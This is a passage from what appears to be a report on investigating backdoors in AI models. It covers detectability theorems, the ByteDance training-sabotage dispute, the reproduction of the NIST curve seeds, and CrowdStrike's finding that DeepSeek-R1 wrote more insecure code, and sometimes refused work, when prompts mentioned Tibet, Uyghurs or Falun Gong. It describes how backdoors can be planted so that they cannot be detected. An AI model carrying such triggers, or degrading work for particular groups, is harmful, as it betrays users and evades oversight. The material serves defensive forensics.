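Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied the numbers in a list by secret weights, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker's models memorized examples without learning the rule. They were 82% to 87% accurate on their training lists but, like the defender's models, were at chance on new ones.

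Labeled examples may be hard to get. In another test, Kaneko had the defender use trigger inversion to propose inputs and label them with the backdoored model's own answers. The triggers required up to ten phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, this method worked as well as having the correct labels. With ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

The theorem is also about reconstructing a rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The reconstructed rule may be another model that recognizes triggers rather than a description that a person can read. Such a model could help a company block triggers, but an investigator can already check any single input by running the suspect model on it.

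### Why the results are compatible

The attackers in these theorems control different things, and the testers have different tasks.

| What the attacker controls | What the tester has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model | Inputs and outputs | No efficient tester can detect a signature backdoor |
| The random numbers used in training | The weights and training data | No efficient tester can detect the backdoor in two simple kinds of network |
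| The random first layer | The weights | Even unlimited computing gives a tester little advantage if the layer compresses enough |
| Only the labels of poisoned examples | The weights and enough labeled trigger examples | The tester can reconstruct the rule |

Nobody can feasibly learn a signature checker from examples, so by Kaneko's theorem, an attacker cannot teach one to a model through labels. Goldwasser and colleagues instead consider an attacker who builds the checker directly into the model, and they expected that data poisoning would probably not produce backdoors that are undetectable in their strict sense.

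Kaneko's theorem excludes poisoning with training text that an attacker has optimized to teach a trigger, as Bouaziz and colleagues did, because that text can contain information about the rule. The theorem is also consistent with the argument about cats in hats, because an investigator could learn that hats produce the answer "cat" without learning who put the hats there.

### Starting from a triggering input

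The undetectability theorems concern a tester who has a model but no trigger. An investigator who has an input that causes the misbehavior is in a better position. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a game closer to this situation, where the tester receives either an honest model with a random input or a tampered model with its trigger, and must decide which it received.

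The tester predicts how the original model would have answered the input, using the suspect model's answers to random ordinary inputs. If the suspect model's actual answer differs from the prediction, the tester suspects a backdoor. This works because the tampered model almost always agrees with the original. If they differ on one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including such an input. The tester repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote.

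A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch in this game. With unlimited computing time, the tester's chance of losing is at most roughly proportional to

d × ε

where ε is the share of inputs on which the models may differ and d is the VC dimension of the kind of model involved. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which such models can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. It is so large for current language models that this formula promises little about them. With limited computing time, Christiano and colleagues showed that a tester can still defend any kind of model that is efficient to learn. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient tester can do so for all programs of reasonable size.

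The game also requires a random trigger, chosen after the original model. Without this rule, an attacker could start with a model that had one odd answer, correct that answer, and make a different one odd. The original and tampered models would then look alike. A real attacker may choose the trigger rather than pick it at random, as someone who targeted Larkspur presumably would have.

The game pairs an honest model with a random input, but investigators usually examine an input because the model has already behaved strangely on it. The tester's strategy would also flag a natural exception in an honest model, since the model's answer would differ from the prediction. The strategy can therefore confirm that an answer is unusual for the model, but not that someone planted it.

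With a signature backdoor, one triggering input is enough to show that the tampered model differs from a trusted original. That input doesn't help anyone make another trigger, and it stops working if any part of the signed message or the signature is changed. An investigator would therefore learn almost nothing about the rule that activates the backdoor by shortening or rewording the trigger, although the weights might still reveal the signature check.

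The white-box backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues planted in random networks are much easier to reproduce. Their trigger is a fixed change to the input, so an investigator who has both the original and the altered version can recover it by subtracting one from the other. Adding that change to other inputs should make the model misclassify them too. Such misclassifications are weaker evidence of planting than they seem, because Bogdanov and colleagues report that in one of these constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples.

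A triggering input reveals the most about backdoors of the kind Bogdanov and colleagues describe. Under their assumptions, no efficient process can find a sufficiently close collision without the secret pattern, so ordinary use should not produce one by chance. If an investigator found such a collision in a network that met the conditions, it would be strong evidence that someone knew the pattern, even though inspecting the weights would reveal nothing. The pattern might still have a harmless purpose, because the team also proposes that developers use such patterns to prove they trained a model.

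The Larkspur flaw appears in many different requests that mention the name, so it does not behave like a signature. A model can easily learn from labeled examples that the name triggers the flaw, which makes Kaneko's theorem more relevant here than the undetectability results. The company could collect flawed and sound answers and work out which requests set off the flaw. But Kaneko's proof does not depend on the attacker's motive, so the company would recover the same rule if the cause were accidental contamination.

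## Judging intent and weighing the evidence

Suppose the provider has retrained the coding assistant without the traced files, and the Larkspur flaw is gone. The company will want to know whether the flaw was sabotage. An accusation of sabotage contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What else could explain that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The traced files caused the flaw | Retraining without them removes it, and retraining without other files does not | Chance differences between training runs |
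| Someone put the files there to change the model | Upload records, or linked accounts that published similar files at the same time | A crawler collected many copies of one careless project |
| A particular person did it | Login records, edit history, drafts on that person's computer | Someone else used the account or had the same access |
| That person meant to cause this flaw | Messages, trial runs, concealment, a benefit from the flaw | An experiment that escaped, or a change with an unexpected effect |

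Each claim depends on the ones above it, so the doubts accumulate. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that the files caused the flaw, 90% sure that someone planted them if they did, 80% sure who planted them if someone did, and 70% sure what that person wanted if the identification is right. The probability that the whole accusation is correct is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 48%.

The fact that someone would benefit from the flaw is weaker evidence of intent than it may seem, because almost any security hole would be useful to some attacker. It is stronger evidence if only a few people could exploit the hole, for example because Larkspur runs on a private network. Concealment is usually better evidence, but an employee who deletes records may be hiding something else, such as the use of pirated code.

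Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, also distinguish whether an AI system caused an incident from why it did. They suggest that investigators might presume malicious intent from the training data alone. This is risky because, as one of their own examples shows, a hiring model trained on data that include race and gender may make illegal decisions even though its developers meant no harm.

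### The sabotage at ByteDance

A dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, shows how far records can support an accusation. The dispute was over interference that made training runs fail. This was not a backdoor, because it did not teach a model a trigger, but the company still had to work out who had interfered and why.

ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. According to TechNode (2024), the company said he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and it sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Social media posts had put the damage at up to $10 million, according to Fortune (2024), but ByteDance called such figures greatly exaggerated.

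A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's reading of the ruling. ByteDance appealed, and iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (October 2026) reported that the appeal was still pending.

Tian admits interfering but disputes the scale and the motive. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) sets out both accounts. In a podcast released in October 2026, Tian said that another intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their programs. He said he responded by using a GPT-written program to stop or freeze that intern's jobs about five times in ten days, and that he never touched anyone else's experiments. On the day the podcast came out, five former colleagues published a web page under their own names, alleging that he sabotaged two projects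 from March to the end of July.

Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) describes the colleagues' technical evidence but stresses that this is one side's account and that Tian had not yet publicly responded. By that account, an engineer found on July 30 that someone had altered a standard software file on one training machine. The change scrambled the order of the training data differently each time, so nobody could reproduce the resulting failures. Apart from the people responsible for the machine, only Tian appeared in its login records for the relevant period. When a manager asked why he had logged in, he reportedly said it was to study the code.

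A login record shows that an account was on a machine, but not what its user did there. The next day, the colleagues say, investigators found scripts in Tian's personal storage that matched months of unexplained faults. That would be much stronger evidence, although its strength would depend on who else could write to that storage. The scripts also reportedly reset the modification dates of the files they changed. If so, those dates don't show when the tampering happened, and an investigator would need logs that the suspect could not edit.

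The two accounts of the method suggest different intents. Stopping a job frees its processors for other people, which fits Tian's explanation. The colleagues describe scripts that corrupted training while the monitoring figures stayed normal, which would keep the processors busy for no useful result. Huxiu argues that this contradicts his stated motive, and adds that the first project affected used fewer than 100 processors, too few to amount to a monopoly on computing power. If the colleagues have described the scripts correctly, an accident is also hard to believe, because a programming error might damage a training run but would be unlikely to disguise the damage and restore the file dates as well.

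Tian's admission and the ruling therefore establish that he interfered with training, but how long he did so and why are still disputed. His accusers also disagree on some points. ByteDance dated the tampering from June and said it had not affected official projects, while the colleagues date it from March and say it affected a video-generation project that was a company priority. iFeng checked the backgrounds of some of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on that project. This supports their claim to have been there but doesn't confirm every detail of their account.

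The size of a penalty is a poor guide to what a court concluded about intent. ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes a separate case as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The court sentenced an engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay his company about 204,000 yuan, less than half of what Tian owes under the civil ruling.

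### Reproducing an innocent origin

Records can also clear someone of suspicion. Sometimes an investigator doesn't need them and can instead repeat the process that produced the suspicious result. A clear recent example comes from cryptography. Elliptic curves are mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages and agree on secret keys. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves, each calculated from a number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

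Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found curves that only it could break. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that this suspicion was not unreasonable, because the agency put a backdoor in another cryptographic standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, was thought to have made the ECDSA curve seeds by scrambling a joking sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". This was the best available explanation, but nobody could find the sentence. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic used its Claude model to show that the seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the clock.

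Valsorda (2026) describes the procedure in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The program gives the current time in seconds to the generator, takes 20 bytes of output as a candidate seed, and checks whether the seed leads to a valid curve. If not, it takes the next 20 bytes. It produces the seed of P-256, one of the published curves, on its 1,842nd attempt when started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. Valsorda wrote an independent version of the program to verify the claim.

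A coincidental match is practically impossible. Twenty bytes can take about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ values. Testing 10,000 candidates per second for two years would cover only about 6 × 10¹¹, so the chance that one matches a given seed by luck is less than 1 in 10³⁶.

The match alone doesn't prove innocence, because the NSA could have tried many starting times and kept the one it liked best. Valsorda calculates that two years contain about 63 million seconds, and that choosing among the first 16 suitable curves for each would have given the NSA about a billion options, or 2³⁰. An attack that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described needed about 2⁷⁰ options, roughly a trillion times as many.

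The allowance for 16 curves covers a part of the procedure that nobody has explained. The procedure generates about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and the omitted seeds include the first valid one from the P-256 run. Valsorda did not need to know why seeds were omitted, because even someone choosing deliberately among the valid seeds would have had too few options for the attack. An investigator can treat a gap in an AI developer's records the same way, by asking how much someone could have achieved within it.

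An explanation that merely sounds natural offers less protection. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) models the choice of a curve as a game in which the designer supplies a curve with supporting data, such as a seed, and the public decides whether to accept it. If the public would accept many different procedures, a dishonest designer can try them all and present whichever gives the desired curve. The false story about the joke also shows that an honest witness can misremember, so a developer may be sincere but wrong about where a dataset came from.

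For Larkspur, the provider could rerun its March data-collection program with the saved settings on archived copies of the same web pages. If the program returns exactly the files that caused the flaw, nobody inside the company needed to add them. This result would not clear whoever wrote the pages, since an attacker could have published them for a crawler to find.

The provider could then repeat the training, but it should not expect identical weights. Schneider and Breitinger note that random starting weights, the order of the data and some hardware calculations can differ between runs. The provider would instead have to compare how often each model writes the flaw, which is much weaker evidence than an exact match.

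### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive names

Nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, so several explanations for its insecure code remain possible. CrowdStrike reported that the share of vulnerable answers rose from 19% to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

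CrowdStrike put each of its 121 wordings in a system prompt that told the model to generate code, and ran each of the 50 tasks five times with each prompt, for 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the language model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

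Random scoring mistakes would not create the gap. If the judge was wrong 9% of the time on both safe and vulnerable code, the true rates would be about 12% and 22%, slightly further apart than the measured ones. But if the word "Tibet" in a program's comments made the judge more likely to mark the code as vulnerable, that could create a gap where none existed. CrowdStrike could test this by removing "Tibet" and similar names from the code and scoring it again.

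The comparison also changes both the kind of system and its location. The list of wordings fits a grid of 12 settings and nine places or groups (with "none" as an option for each), plus 13 named organizations. It should therefore include an industrial control system with no location and another in the United States. Comparing the Tibet results with results for those two would show how much of the increase comes from the place. Repeated attempts at one task also tend to resemble one another, so 250 answers to 50 tasks contain less information than answers to 250 different tasks would.

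CrowdStrike's best guess is that training the model to follow Chinese political rules accidentally made its code worse. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behavior makes it behave badly elsewhere.

DeepSeek-R1's refusals show that training affected how it handles these subjects, but they do not show that the same training made its code less secure. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes planned a detailed answer in its private reasoning and then refused. No outside filter was involved, so the refusals must come from the weights.

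Some press coverage went further than this evidence supports. VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, makes the flaws sound deliberate, and the article describes the results as showing how much DeepSeek "is designed to suppress politically sensitive inputs". That may fairly describe the refusals, but nobody has shown that anyone designed the security flaws.

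The subjects affected do little to show whether the failure is deliberate. Insecure software for Uyghur or Tibetan groups could help someone spy on them, which might suggest sabotage. But political training would also cover these subjects, so an accidental side effect of that training would affect them too.

The kind of flaw is more informative. In one example for a Tibetan financial institution, the model wrote invalid PHP code. In another, it built a working website for a Uyghur community but left the administrator's page open to anyone. A saboteur would normally want code that runs and a flaw that a reviewer might miss. These examples look more like a general loss of quality than sabotage, but CrowdStrike chose them as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

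The table sets out the main explanations and a test for each.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained the model to write flawed code for these groups | Search the training data and company records | Coding examples or instructions that pair the names with flaws |
| Political training had a side effect | Give another model similar political training that contains no code | Its code gets worse when prompts mention the names |
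| Web text had already linked the names with poor code | Test the base model from which DeepSeek built R1 | The gap is already there |
| Any controversial subject lowers the quality of code | Use equally controversial names that have no link to Chinese politics | The gap is about as large for those names |
| The judge reacted to the names | Remove the names before scoring | The gap disappears |

CrowdStrike's prompts already include one candidate for the test with other controversial names, the Islamic State. If security fell by a similar amount with that name, the case for a specifically Chinese political cause would be weaker.

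CrowdStrike found much the same biases, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model on answers from the full DeepSeek-R1. Subliminal learning mostly fails between models with different bases, so the smaller model probably learned the biases from the content of those answers. An investigator who had the answers could look for the biases in them, but would first need to run the same test on the original Llama model, in case it already had them.

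The political-training experiment would best distinguish CrowdStrike's explanation from the others. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of an open model on political questions with approved answers and refusals, and another copy on an equal number of answers and refusals about a neutral subject, with no code in either set. Both copies would then write code for Tibet and for a list of comparable places. If only the politically trained copy wrote worse code for Tibet than for the other places, that would show that political training can produce the effect without a saboteur. Showing that this happened at DeepSeek would still require the company's own records.

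### What an alarm is worth

An investigator can express the strength of such clues as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be under two explanations. Schneider and Breitinger ask a similar question when they compare how likely a suspect system and other models would be to make the decisions seen in an incident. For the question of tampering, the rule is

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if tampered) / P(evidence if clean)

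In the DeepSeek-R1 case, the choice of subjects is about equally likely whether the cause was sabotage or a side effect of political training. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so this evidence barely changes the odds between the two explanations.

The scanner that looks for triggers in memorized text found 36 of 41 tampered models with a fixed payload (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is zero, which would make every alarm proof of tampering. The true rate could be as high as 20.6%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an alarm would be about 4.3 times as likely from a tampered model as from a clean one (a likelihood ratio of 0.878/0.206).

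The probability that a flagged model has been tampered with depends on the base rate, which is the share of all models that someone has tampered with. Nobody knows this share. If it were 1 in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, then 100 of 100,000 models would be tampered with, and the scanner would flag about 88 of them. It would also flag about 20,600 of the 99,900 clean models, so a flagged model would have about a 0.4% chance of having been tampered with.

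That is the pessimistic end of the range. The table shows how the answer changes as the false-alarm rate varies, with the base rate and the 87.8% detection rate held fixed.

| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability that a flagged model is tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 4.3 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 18 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 88 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 878 | 47% |

Even if a scanner wrongly flagged only 1 clean model in 1,000, a flagged model would be about as likely to be clean as tampered with. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is that low, the scanner's developers would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The detection rate is uncertain too, because all 41 tampered models had the same trigger and payload.

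The base rate for deliberate backdoors should fit the case. A model from an anonymous account deserves more suspicion than one with a complete training record. Once people knew about the NSA's backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, they had good reason to start with higher odds that the agency's elliptic curves were backdoored too. An investigator should count such history only once, either in the starting odds or as a separate piece of evidence.

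### A captured trigger and overlapping tests

A captured trigger is much stronger evidence of tampering than a scanner's alarm. Suppose, again only for illustration, that users eventually see a clear trigger and payload in half of the 100 tampered models, as they did with Larkspur in the coding assistant. Suppose also that contamination or a shortcut produces something equally striking in 100 of the 99,900 other models. Of the 150 models with such a trigger, 50 were tampered with, so capturing one raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to 33%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 500.

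The scanner's ratio of 4.3 doesn't apply if the scanner is run next, because its false-alarm rate came from ordinary clean models. Each of the remaining 100 innocent models has learned a strong association between a trigger and a payload, which is what the scanner detects. If it flags 88% of them, the same rate as for tampered models, it will flag 44 tampered models and 88 innocent ones. The probability will then still be 33%, whereas multiplying by 4.3 would have raised it to 68%.

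The correct way to combine two results, A and B, is to ask what B adds once A is known:

combined ratio = ratio of A × P(B if tampered and A) / P(B if clean and A)

Suppose two scanners each have a ratio of 4.3. If their errors were unrelated, two alarms would have a combined ratio of about 18. But suppose that, among the models the first scanner flags, the second also flags 95% of the tampered ones and 80% of the clean ones. Its alarm then multiplies the ratio by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, giving a combined ratio of about 5. Scanners often share errors because they react to the same features. Tanveer's two weight tests, for example, are based on the same weight changes, so a flag from both is not two independent findings.

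Evidence from outside the model is more likely to add something new. Suppose the provider finds that the files behind a captured trigger came from several accounts that one person had opened on the same day. If that happens in 40% of poisoning cases and 1% of accidents, it would be true of 20 of the 50 tampered models and 1 of the 100 innocent ones. This raises the probability of tampering to 20 in 21, or about 95%.

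The provider would have to estimate those two percentages from real uploads. The estimate for accidents needs particular care because students in a programming class might all submit the same flawed exercise from accounts opened on the same day, either by the students themselves or by their teacher.
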